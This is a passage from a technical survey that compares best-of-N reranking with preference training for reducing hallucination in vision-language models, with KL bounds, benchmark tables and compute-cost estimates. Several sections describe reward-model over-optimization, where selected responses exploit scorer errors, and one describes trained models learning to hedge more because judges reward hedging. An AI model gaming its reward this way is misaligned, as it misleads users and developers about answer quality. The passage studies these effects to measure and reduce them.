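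Changing the question can remove some shared errors even when the same model does the checking. In *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that hallucinations were about ten times as frequent in the rest of a LLaVA 1.5 caption as in its first fifth. They attribute this to the model relying more on its own earlier text and less on the image. Their method therefore asks the model to describe any element of the image in one word or phrase, and measures the probability that it would answer with each object's name. Earlier caption text cannot influence this probability.

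The new probability ranked a real object above an invented one 85% of the time, compared with 69% for the object's probability within the caption and 50% for guessing. But a fresh question can't correct the error when the model misidentifies an object every time it processes the image, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-N selection changes which responses a user sees, and one can calculate how far the new distribution can be from the original. Give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's samples that score below it, with ties broken at random. An ordinary sample has a uniform rank. The best of $N$ has a rank with density $N u^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ samples must all fall below it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of ranks is

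$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this expression for the divergence between the selected responses and the original ones. The expression is exact if no two samples have the same score. If some do, it is an upper bound, because breaking ties changes the ranks without necessarily changing the text.

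The bound is 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16, 3.17 for 64 and 10.0 for 60,000. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds slightly less than 0.7, so even a very large number moves the output only moderately far.

Tied scores can keep the true shift well below the bound. The pass-or-fail checker in the example passes 51.85% of answers when $p = 0.455$. As $N$ grows, the returned answer becomes a random draw from the answers that pass, and the divergence approaches $-\log 0.5185 \approx 0.66$. Counts of rejected claims often tie too, so the bound may be much larger than the actual shift from reranking by those counts.

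Adding candidates brings diminishing returns even with a perfect scorer. If response quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 4 responses is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 and the best of 64 is 2.34. For a large number of candidates $N$, the gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log N}$.

### When more candidates make the answer worse

With an imperfect scorer, the gain can shrink instead of just leveling off. As $N$ grows, selection reaches rarer responses, including some that score highly only because the scorer is wrong about them. Beyond some point, the chosen response's score keeps rising while its real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

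If one sample in a thousand is a bad description that the scorer would rank above everything else, the chance that such a description appears and wins is 1.6% with 16 candidates, 6% with 64 and 63% with 1,000. An answer with no checkable claims is one example when the score counts only rejected claims, though it may tie for first with faithful answers.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on text-only models. People's judgements were too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for them as the true standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which the team used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team then selected responses with the small models and scored the winners with the large one. The true score first rose and then fell, following

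$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence of the selected responses from the original ones, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the scorer. The team chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

The gain is largest at $d = a/2b$. If $a/b = 4$, a ratio invented for illustration, the best number of candidates is about 150. Sixteen candidates already give 90% of the maximum gain, and the gain doesn't fall back to zero until about 24 million candidates. With these constants, going far past the peak would waste a lot of computation before it made answers worse than a single sample.

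Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger answering model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. Using a stronger answering model therefore did not make the reward model safer to optimize against.

Ordinary random noise can't explain the fall in quality. If quality and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing a candidate with a higher score always raises expected quality, though by less than the score rises. If quality and errors have equal variance, expected quality rises half as much as the score. A fall in quality requires a different kind of error, such as rare but very large overestimates.

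Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a theoretical account of the trade-off. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the scorer's average squared error on ordinary samples. Compared with an alternative model that gives better responses, best-of-N falls short by at most about

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

once $N$ is large enough. $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and $C$ is large if the original model rarely produces the alternative's responses. Huang and colleagues call $C$ a coverage coefficient, but it has nothing to do with how much of an image a description mentions.

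The term with $N$ in the denominator shrinks as $N$ grows because the candidates are more likely to include a good response. The other term grows because best-of-N can make any response up to $N$ times as likely, including one the scorer misjudges. The average squared error on the chosen responses can therefore be as high as $N\varepsilon^2$. If a scorer is wrong by one point on one sample in a thousand and otherwise right, $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$, and the second term, $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, is 0.13 with 16 candidates and 0.32 with 100. The actual average error on the chosen response is smaller, at most about 0.016 and 0.095 respectively, because it cannot exceed the chance that a misjudged response is among the candidates.

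This guarantee covers the worst case, so the actual loss may be smaller, but Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss does grow with $\sqrt{N}$. Their method chooses at random among the high-scoring responses, with probabilities that rise with the score, so that one badly misjudged response doesn't automatically win. On text-only school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while their method avoided the decline.

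The amount of data behind the scorer also limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the quality of responses as normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. If a scorer learns from $M$ comparisons and selection moves the output by a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain is at most

$$s \sqrt{2 \min\{ K,\; \log(1 + 2qM) \}}$$

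where $q$ is the chance that a response in the data is relevant to the current prompt. The limit on $K$ matches the diminishing returns of a perfect scorer. The limit on $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and this simple model assumes the scorer knows nothing about any others.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction on text, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard. They trained scorers on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, and chose among up to 8,192 candidates. For a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters, the best gain was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% over that range of $M$. A line in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but lines in $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. A developer who wants to benefit from far more candidates would therefore need a great many more labels.

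*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimization also occurs in preference-training methods like DPO. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove it.

### Results on visual reasoning

When the correct answers are known, one can count how often the candidates include a correct one and see how much selection could improve. *VisConf* (Usman, Ayub and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 step-by-step solutions per question from three vision-language models. Its score multiplies a solution's average confidence by its average attention to the image. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU that leaves out questions a model can answer without the image. A randomly chosen solution is correct 41.20% of the time.

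| Method | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one candidate is right | 80.31% | 88.10% | 92.95% |
| Highest VisConf score | 43.57% | 43.44% | 43.06% |
| Majority vote | 45.30% | 46.38% | 46.88% |
| Vote weighted by VisConf rank | 46.12% | 47.24% | 48.38% |

Going from 8 to 32 candidates made the right answer available for 13% more of the questions, but choosing the highest-scoring candidate became slightly less accurate. Across three benchmarks, the score ranked a right solution above a wrong one for the same question only 55% of the time.

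However, the top row overstates what a perfect selector could achieve, because many questions are multiple-choice. With four options, eight random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time. Many of the candidates with the right answer may therefore have reached it through bad reasoning.

In the same experiments, adding candidates lowered accuracy when Usman and colleagues ranked them with LookBack, the score by Cho and colleagues that combines token probabilities with attention to the image. With the constants that LookBack's developers suggest for general use, InternVL3-8B's average accuracy fell from 56.31% with 8 candidates to 52.99% with 32, below the 56.55% from choosing a solution at random. With different constants, accuracy stayed above the random level, at 57.84%, but still declined slightly with more candidates.

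Weighted voting with the first set of LookBack scores rose from 60.78% to 62.07%. Voting is safer because each solution contributes only a small part of the total, so one badly overrated solution has little effect. But voting does not work for long descriptions, because they almost never match each other.

The benefit also depends on the kind of question. Ahmadpour and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on 20 categories of MMBench, most of which test recognition and perception. Summing their results gives 129 correct answers out of 162 with best-of-N, 132 without it and 140 with majority voting. No category has more than nine questions, so the differences are small. They suggest that voting can't help when the model misreads the image at the start and every solution builds on that error, but they did not test this directly.

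Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) offer some indirect support in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, where they tested voting over several step-by-step answers without a separate scorer. For each of seven Qwen models, voting beat a single step-by-step answer on the mathematics benchmark WeMath, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. On HallusionBench, which tests both perception and visual reasoning, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.5. The results may differ because arithmetic slips vary between samples while misreadings of the image tend to repeat, but other differences between the benchmarks could also explain the gap.

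Step-by-step reasoning can harm perception. On RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70.20% when it answered directly and 65.88% with a single step-by-step answer. Voting over several such answers raised the score only to 66.01%.

### Results on hallucination

There is less evidence on how hallucination changes with $N$. Liu and colleagues scored each caption by the average probability of its objects under their one-word question. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, going from one sample to ten reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 50.2% to 28.8%. If the samples were independent and the score perfect, ten samples would have reduced it to 0.1%.

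The team compared selection with another way of using the candidates. It removes every sentence that contains a doubtful object, then asks the model to combine what remains into a new caption. Each cell gives the share of captions with a hallucinated object, followed by the F1 score for objects, on 500 COCO images:

| Model | One greedy caption | Best of 10 | Three captions filtered and combined |
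|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 50.0% / 75.1 | 28.8% / 76.7 | 22.8% / 76.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 45.8% / 77.0 | 24.0% / 77.2 | 21.2% / 76.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 60.8% / 71.6 | 34.2% / 74.5 | 13.2% / 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.6% / 74.4 | 16.6% / 72.7 | 8.4% / 70.6 |

Choosing the best of ten candidates multiplied the odds of a caption without a hallucinated object by 2.5 to 3 for all four models. The hypothetical checker multiplied them by 4.5, so its 79% ceiling may be too high for this kind of score. The experiment stopped at ten candidates, so it can't show whether the hallucination rate would level off or rise again with hundreds.

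Selection also lowered LLaVA 1.5 7B's object recall, the share of real objects its captions mention, from 77.1% with one sample to 70.4% with ten. The scoring method may contribute to this, since a model asked to name any one element tends to name something prominent. A small but real object then gets a low probability and lowers the caption's average.

Other results on descriptions also show that generating more candidates is not enough by itself. LookBack's choices among 25 LLaVA 1.5 descriptions fell well short of the best available. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* found little improvement from sampling several candidates for each sentence. The paper suggests that the candidates may have been too similar, or the classifier that scored them too inaccurate.

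## Faithfulness gains compared with preference training

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, compared reranking with training, using the same human labels for both. Reranking 16 candidates did about as well as training, and reranking 64 did slightly better. The labels came from people rather than an automated checker, but this is the closest direct comparison of the two methods on long image descriptions.

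### One set of human labels, two methods

The team's dataset, M-HalDetect, contains 16,000 descriptions sampled from the model InstructBLIP, four for each of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators marked segments of text as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, with "unsure" as a last resort. False objects, attributes and relations all count as inaccurate. Analysis means subjective interpretation, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life. A sentence can contain several kinds of segment.

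For reranking, the team turned a copy of InstructBLIP into a reward model that classifies whole sentences as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. A sentence with any inaccurate or unsure segment counts as inaccurate. The team kept analysis as a separate class because a two-class version that treated it as accurate gave it very high scores and so favoured descriptions full of subjective remarks. The three-class model classified 71.4% of held-out sentences correctly.

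If $p_i$ is the model's probability that sentence $i$ contains no hallucination, a description with $m$ sentences scores

$$-\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_i$$

and the description with the lowest score wins. Since this is an average, extra safe sentences dilute a false one, as they do when a score uses the proportion of rejected claims.

For training, Gunjal and colleagues changed DPO so that it needs no pairs. Their fine-grained DPO treats every marked segment as a separate example with the loss

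$$-\log \sigma(\beta k), \qquad k = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the segment is accurate} \\ -r & \text{if it is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the segment's log-ratio, given the image, the prompt and all the text before it. Training makes accurate segments more probable and inaccurate ones less probable. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value the team used, halving the probability of an inaccurate segment lowers its loss from 0.69 to 0.53.

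This loss uses the labels more precisely than the reward model does because it penalizes only the false part of a sentence. But it can learn only from the descriptions in the dataset, while the reward model judges the candidates for each new image. Gunjal and colleagues say this difference is why the best reranking result was better than the result from training.

### What a test on 50 images can show

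People then marked new descriptions of 50 other COCO images in the same way. The human rating in the table is the share of words not marked inaccurate, excluding analysis. Temperature controls the randomness of sampling. A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, and 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

| InstructBLIP | Human rating | Reward model's score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
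| Untrained, temperature 0 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Trained, temperature 0 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Trained, temperature 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Best of 16 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Best of 64 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Worst of 64 | 0.53 | 1.76 |

Training reduced the share of inaccurate words from 29% to 17%, and choosing the best of 64 candidates reduced it to 13%. The human rating rose 11 points from greedy decoding to the best of 16, but only 5 more from the best of 16 to the best of 64. The reward model's own score levelled off more sharply than the human rating.

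Fifty images are too few to show which method is better. Gunjal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but if the accurate share varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an assumed figure), the standard error of a difference between two methods is roughly 0.04, or somewhat less if the same images are hard for both. Both methods' gains over the untrained model are about three standard errors. The gap between training and the best of 64 is about one standard error, and the gap between training and the best of 16 is about a quarter of one.

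Sampling also affects the comparison. The trained model lost eight points when the team sampled from it instead of decoding greedily. Reranking needs sampled candidates, which may be worse on average than the greedy description in the top row. If so, its gain over an ordinary sample would be larger than 11 points.

The reward model's scores alone would have been misleading. Human raters scored best-of-16 reranking and the trained model nearly equally, but the reward model scored the reranked descriptions much better (0.36 against 0.48), because reranking also favours descriptions that the reward model overrates.

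Neither column measures coverage. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise after training. When they trained against analysis as well as inaccurate text, the human rating fell to 0.70 at temperature 0 and 0.58 at temperature 1. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, and the team suspects that suppressing this sentence made the model keep writing after it had run out of accurate things to describe.

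The reward model also worked on other models' text. Choosing the best of 16 raised the accurate share from 80.5% to 83.4% for LLaVA and from 47.6% to 70.7% for mPLUG-Owl. (The paper's abstract puts the reduction in mPLUG-Owl's hallucinations at 57%, but these figures give 44%.)

### Both methods on Qwen3-VL

A newer study also found gains of similar size. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, used automatic verifiers to label candidate captions from Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. They trained a very small scorer on these labels:

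$$s(x, y) = w^{\top} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

The scorer uses $h_t$, the internal state of a frozen Qwen3-VL model at the $t$-th token of the caption, and a list of weights $w$, which has 2,048 entries for the smaller model. Training changes only $w$. Reranking with this scorer lowered hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR. One round of DPO on preference pairs from the model's own outputs lowered it by 3 to 6 points and did not reduce question-answering accuracy.

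The ranges overlap, so the study doesn't show that either method is better. Both could probably improve, since a scorer with a few thousand weights is about as simple as a reward model can be, and RLAIF-V used four rounds of DPO.

Li and colleagues also found that a reranker trained on badly chosen pairs can be worse than no reranker. They trained one scorer to prefer human captions to the model's own captions of the same images. In every best-of-N test, it picked captions with more hallucinations, apparently because it had learned to recognize human style. Preference training has the same weakness. RLAIF-V's results were also much worse when the preferred responses were human-corrected text.

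The RLAIF-V pairs were better suited to preference training than to this kind of scorer. Trained on 15,000 of them, the small scorer was 3 to 4 points less accurate on a reward-model benchmark than one trained on captions with a single altered fact. When the team trained the whole model on the same pairs, accuracy rose by 11 points to 61.3%. The pairs evidently contained information that a linear layer on frozen states could not extract. A comparison of reranking with training therefore depends on the scorer's capacity, even if the feedback is identical.

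### RLAIF-V's gains from training alone

The largest reductions in hallucination come from RLAIF-V's four rounds of training. The table shows both models before and after training, with one response per prompt and no reranking. MMStar tests general ability with 1,500 difficult questions.

| Measure | LLaVA 1.5 7B | OmniLMM 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: descriptions with a hallucinated object | 54.5% → 10.5% | 19.4% → 4.5% |
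| Object HalBench: mentioned objects that are false | 27.8% → 5.2% | 10.9% → 2.9% |
| MHumanEval: responses with a hallucination | 67.1% → 44.5% | 52.7% → 35.6% |
| MMHal-Bench: responses with a hallucination | 63.5% → 32.3% | 36.5% → 32.3% |
| RefoMB: trustworthiness wins against GPT-4V | 36.9% → 47.2% | 44.7% → 58.1% |
| AMBER yes-no questions: accuracy | 73.5% → 76.8% | 86.5% → 88.0% |
| AMBER yes-no questions: F1 | 77.7 → 84.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 |
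| MMStar: score | 33.3 → 35.4 | 39.7 → 40.9 |

For LLaVA 1.5, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell by 81%, but the share of responses in which human raters found any hallucination fell by only 34%. The raters counted wrong colours, numbers and positions as well as invented objects, and they still found an error in nearly half of the trained model's responses.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model also hallucinated less than its 34-billion-parameter labeller, LLaVA-NeXT, which had hallucination rates of 12.6% on Object HalBench and 53.4% on MHumanEval. Training on a model's labels can therefore make another model more faithful than the labeller. This makes sense if answering a question about one claim is easier than writing a whole description without errors.

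Training multiplied the odds of a description without hallucinated objects by about ten for LLaVA 1.5 and five for OmniLMM. In the best-of-10 test in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, the odds rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3, but that test used different prompts and a weaker kind of score, the model's own probabilities. On MHumanEval, training improved the odds by a factor of only 2.5 for LLaVA 1.5 and 2 for OmniLMM.

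The published results don't compare reranking with preference training under matched conditions. Yu and colleagues reranked untrained LLaVA 1.5's descriptions using the 12-billion-parameter model's reward, which came from OmniLMM's verdicts on its own responses, but the training results in the table come from LLaVA-NeXT's verdicts on LLaVA 1.5's responses.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a direct comparison. They trained LLaVA 1.5 on the pairs from the first round of OmniLMM's training, so the feedback had the same origin as the reward in the reranking test. Both training and reranking reduced hallucination on Object HalBench. But the training pairs came from only one round, while the reward came from a larger model that had completed all four.

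A matched test would be simple to set up. LLaVA-NeXT could check the claims in 32 responses from LLaVA 1.5 without preference training, and a program could return the response with the fewest rejected claims. The result would be directly comparable to the 10.5% from preference training, especially if the test also measured coverage.

### What training can change that reranking cannot

Training on long responses also improved LLaVA 1.5's answers to AMBER's yes-no questions, from 73.5% to 76.8% correct. Reranking can't help much with these questions, because a scorer that chooses between "yes" and "no" is answering the question itself. If LLaVA-NeXT did the scoring, the result would be LLaVA-NeXT's answer.

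Training can also help with photographs on which selection fails because the model almost never samples a faithful description. Training on other images could make faithful samples more common, for example by teaching the model not to mention a bench just because someone is sitting.

The faithfulness gains from preference training depend on the training examples resembling the model's own mistakes. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 on the human corrections from RLHF-V, and 28.5% of its descriptions then contained a hallucinated object. When they instead trained it on its own responses to the same instructions, checked by LLaVA-NeXT, the figure was 10.1%. They attribute the gap to the RLHF-V data, which came from a few other models with different hallucinations. A reranker that checks claims directly avoids this problem because it examines the candidates it chooses from. A learned reward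 model avoids it only partly, since its training data may come from other models.

### Selection as a form of reward maximization

Both methods raise the probability of high-scoring responses, and for best-of-N selection one can write down by how much. As before, let $u(y)$ be the share of the model's samples that score below $y$. Ignoring ties, the probability that selection returns $y$ is

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = N\, u(y)^{N-1}\, \pi(y \mid x)$$

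With 16 candidates, the top-ranked response becomes 16 times as likely as before. A response that outscores 90% of samples becomes 3.3 times as likely, and one in the middle of the ranking becomes about 1/2,000 as likely.

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_N(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = (N-1) \log u(y) + \log N$$

This has the same form as the solution to the reward-maximization problem behind DPO, where the log-ratio is $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$. Best-of-N selection therefore exactly solves that problem for the reward $r = \log u(y)$ and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. Adding candidates lowers $\beta$, which weakens the pull towards the original model.

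The reward in this formula depends only on a response's rank, so how far apart two scores are doesn't matter, just as in DPO's pairs. But selection can make a response at most $N$ times as likely, while training has no such limit.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats best-of-N as a way to use more computation at inference rather than as a competing training method. It adds that best-of-N and training can still be compared in some respects, such as how far each moves the output from the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This comparison would show whether training reduces hallucination more because it uses the feedback better or because it moves the model further.

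### Storing the effect of selection in the weights

If selection defines a new distribution of responses, a developer can train a model to sample from it directly. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea for text-only models. The trained model produces one response per prompt, which should resemble the best of $N$ from the original model.

Their training objective is a Jeffreys divergence, which combines the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, one can write it as

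$$(1-\gamma)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_N)$$

The term weighted by $1-\gamma$ is an average over selected responses, and it penalizes the model for giving them a low probability. Minimizing this term alone is ordinary supervised training on those responses. The other term is an average over the trained model's own samples. It penalizes samples that selection would rarely return, so the model also learns what to avoid.

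BOND works in steps, with an anchor model that moves as training proceeds. The best of four responses, each of which is already the best of four, is the best of 16. If each round reproduced best-of-4 selection perfectly, four rounds would be equivalent to choosing the best of 256. The scorer's errors would then have as much influence as they do with 256 candidates, so repeated training can lead to over-optimization even if each round uses only a few samples.

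Sessa and colleagues found that BOND outperformed other reinforcement-learning methods on several benchmarks with Google's Gemma models. Those tests did not include images, but the VisVM experiment follows a similar principle. In it, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT on descriptions from their search. The fine-tuned model hallucinated less on COCO than LLaVA-NeXT did with the search, but more on MMHal-Bench.

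Whether inference-time search or training with the same scorer performs better depends on the benchmark, though the fine-tuned model may do better on COCO partly because it mentions less. Deria and colleagues repeated the training procedure with 23,240 captions from their own search method and also found that hallucination fell after training.

### Claim-level rewards in recent training

Recent work on captions often replaces preference pairs with reinforcement learning, commonly group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples several captions for one image, and a judge gives each a reward. Training makes the captions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The sampling and scoring resemble best-of-N selection, but GRPO uses all the scores instead of only the highest.

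*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) applies GRPO to Qwen3-VL-32B, with eight captions for each of 10,000 images. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each caption with a reference caption and lists the differences. It then checks both sides of each difference against the image, so the reference can be wrong too. If there are $D$ differences, one version of the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_{\mathrm{cap}} - E_{\mathrm{ref}}}{2\, W D}$$

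where $E_{\mathrm{cap}}$ and $E_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the error counts of the two captions, weighted by severity, and $W$ is the largest weight. (The method limits the result to the range from 0 to 1.) Suppose the judge finds ten differences, with weighted errors of 3 for the model's caption and 5 for the reference, and the largest weight is 1.6. The reward is then 0.56, slightly above the 0.5 that a caption as good as the reference would get.

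Missing details count as errors alongside false ones, so the severity weights affect the balance between accuracy and completeness. On 160 images with human-written captions, the averages were:

| Weights for minor, medium and severe errors | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

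Penalizing severe errors more heavily reduced hallucinations by 0.86 per caption but increased missing facts by 0.43. Training with a single overall grade instead of claim differences also reduced hallucinations, but it made the captions much shorter and less complete. On a separate captioning benchmark, average F1 was 69.5 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 65.8 with an overall grade and no reference caption, and rose to 71.5 with the claim-based reward.

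Gemini judged the captions in both training and the 160-image test, so some of the improvement could come from fitting Gemini's preferences. Three human experts agreed with 87% of its verdicts on about 300 claims. GPT-5.2's counts of hallucinations and missing facts in the same captions correlated only moderately with Gemini's, at 0.54 and 0.33.

*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* found similar results for video with its reward, CuRe. The study fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on captions by Gemini, then tried several rewards from that starting point. The DREAM-1K benchmark compares the events in a caption with those in a reference description. VCapsBench tests whether a caption contains the answers to questions about the video, and a lower inconsistency rate is better.

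| Training | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | VCapsBench inconsistency | VCapsBench coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 31.37% | 38.75% | 16.81% | 77.51% |
| With a whole-caption reward | 36.53% | 38.35% | 15.65% | 77.27% |
| With plain claim precision and recall | 42.03% | 35.99% | 16.59% | 78.03% |
| With CuRe | 48.21% | 36.26% | 13.78% | 78.60% |

CuRe raised precision by nearly 17 points and lowered recall by 2.5. Part of the precision gain may come from learning what reference captions usually mention, because CuRe gives only half credit for true details that the reference lacks. But the inconsistency rate also fell, and on EventHallusion, a test of invented events, the final model scored 69.5%, compared with 58.9% for the original Qwen3-VL.

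Training can also amplify a judge's bias. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) added phrases such as "appears to be" to 96 responses without changing their claims. Three current language-model judges gave the hedged versions higher scores. In an existing set of pairs labelled by such judges, the preferred responses hedged 1.48 times as often as the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA 1.5 hedged 2.3 times as often as before.

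Picking the preferred response from every pair would have raised hedging to only about 1.2 times the pairs' average. The two figures have different baselines, since the pairs came from 12 models, but they illustrate how a trained model can learn to hedge more than any of its examples. This risk is specific to training, because a reranker only chooses among existing candidates and can't hedge more than the most hedged of them.

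*RLSF-V* (2026) ranks a model's responses by the model's own confidence in important words, such as nouns and verbs, instead of using outside judges. DPO on about 10,000 examples ranked this way gave results competitive with methods that rely on people or stronger models. The confidence score could also be used to rerank responses to a new image, because it requires no labeller or reference caption.

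## Compute cost compared with preference training

A developer pays for preference training once, and afterwards the model writes one response per prompt at the usual cost. Reranking can be cheap to set up, but it multiplies the work behind every answer. If training costs $F$ and reranking adds $e$ to the cost of each answer, the two cost the same after

$$Q^* = \frac{F}{e}$$

answers. Training is cheaper above that number, and reranking is cheaper below it.

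### The cost of one reranked answer

Let $g$ be the cost of generating a response, $s$ the cost of splitting it into claims and turning these into questions, and $c$ the cost of checking one claim. Let $f$ be the cost of a scoring pass, in which a model reads a finished response and computes its probability. With $N$ candidates of $m$ claims each, one answer costs

$$N\,(g + s + m\,c) \qquad \text{or} \qquad N\,(g + 2f)$$

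with direct claim checking and with self-feedback, respectively.

RLAIF-V's 7-billion-parameter model used $N = 32$. If each response contains 10 claims, direct checking requires generating 32 responses, splitting each into claims and running 320 claim checks to return one answer. Self-feedback takes 64 scoring passes, because both the trained model and the starting model must score every candidate. If the software saves the trained model's probabilities during generation, 32 passes are enough. A scoring pass is also faster than generation, because the model processes all the tokens of a finished text at once. LookBack adds even less computation, since it uses probabilities and attention weights that the answering model computes anyway.

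However, the self-feedback score requires a preference-trained model, so a developer who has to train one needs compute for both the one-time training and the extra candidates.

### What a shared image prefix saves

Before a model writes its first word, it processes the image and the prompt and stores the intermediate results. All samples for that prompt can reuse them. Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026), in *AVIS*, approximate the computation for $K$ samples as

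$$F_v + C\,(n_v + n_q + K\,T)$$

where $F_v$ is the cost of encoding the image, $C$ is the language model's cost per token, and $n_v$ and $n_q$ are the numbers of image and prompt tokens. $T$ is the number of tokens in each response. Only the last term grows with the number of samples.

Across 18 image and video benchmarks, generating five samples from Qwen2.5-VL-7B took between 1.04 and 1.71 times the computation of generating one. The increase is small when most of the tokens come from the image or video, and larger when the answers are long.

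Claim checks benefit even more, because each adds only a short question and a one-word answer. Suppose that an image takes 1,000 tokens, the prompt and each question take 20, and a response takes 100 (all invented figures). The language models then process this many tokens for one answer:

| Step | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 32 responses from a 7B model | 35,840 | 4,220 |
| 320 claim checks by a 34B labeller | 326,400 | 7,400 |
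| Computation relative to one ordinary response | about 1,450 times | about 36 times |

The last row counts each labeller token as 34/7 of a smaller-model token and excludes image encoding and claim splitting. Even with sharing, the labeller accounts for about nine-tenths of the compute. Merging equivalent claims from different candidates, as Best-of-Evidence does, would further reduce the labeller's compute.

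### Why latency and total computation differ

Latency is the time a user waits for an answer, while total computation determines how much hardware a service needs. A GPU generating a single response spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory. It can use the same weights for several responses at once, so generating candidates in a batch takes much less time than generating them one after another. In a test by Jeddi and colleagues, 100 questions took 795 seconds with one sample each and 810 seconds with five samples each.

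MRGD, which selects sentence by sentence, has to wait for the scores before it can continue. Mañas and colleagues timed it on one A100 GPU with LLaVA 1.5 7B:

| Method | Time per caption | Mentioned objects that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.35 seconds | 15.05% |
| MRGD, 10 samples per sentence | 6.79 seconds | 5.76% |
| MRGD, 30 samples per sentence | 14.78 seconds | 4.53% |

With 30 samples, MRGD generates about 30 times as much text as greedy decoding but takes 11 times as long. Most of the improvement comes from the first 10 samples. The other 20 add eight seconds and lower false mentions by 1.2 points. Extra computation without a good scorer didn't help. Beam search, which keeps the most probable partial responses, took 15.14 seconds with 30 beams, though in slower software, and 15.68% of the objects it mentioned were false.

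Timings depend heavily on how the software runs the samples. Sammani and colleagues measured an average of 5.9 seconds for one step-by-step answer from Qwen3-VL-8B and 44.8 seconds for a majority vote over several answers. The difference is consistent with the samples running mostly one after another.

Direct claim checking adds some delay even with unlimited hardware, because the stages for each candidate must run in order. The splitter cannot start until a response is complete, and the labeller cannot start until it has the questions. The software can still process all the candidates in parallel within each stage.

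A busy server has less spare capacity for a batch. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) describe in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* how extra responses can slow each generation step and make new requests wait. A batch also finishes only when its longest response does. When the server is busy, total computation is a better measure of the load from reranking, because one user's candidates take up capacity that could serve others.

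### What RLAIF-V's training cost

Yu and colleagues report the time for both models on a machine with eight A100 GPUs:

| | 7B model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 48 hours | 50 hours |
| Training | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| Total in GPU-hours | 432 | 464 |

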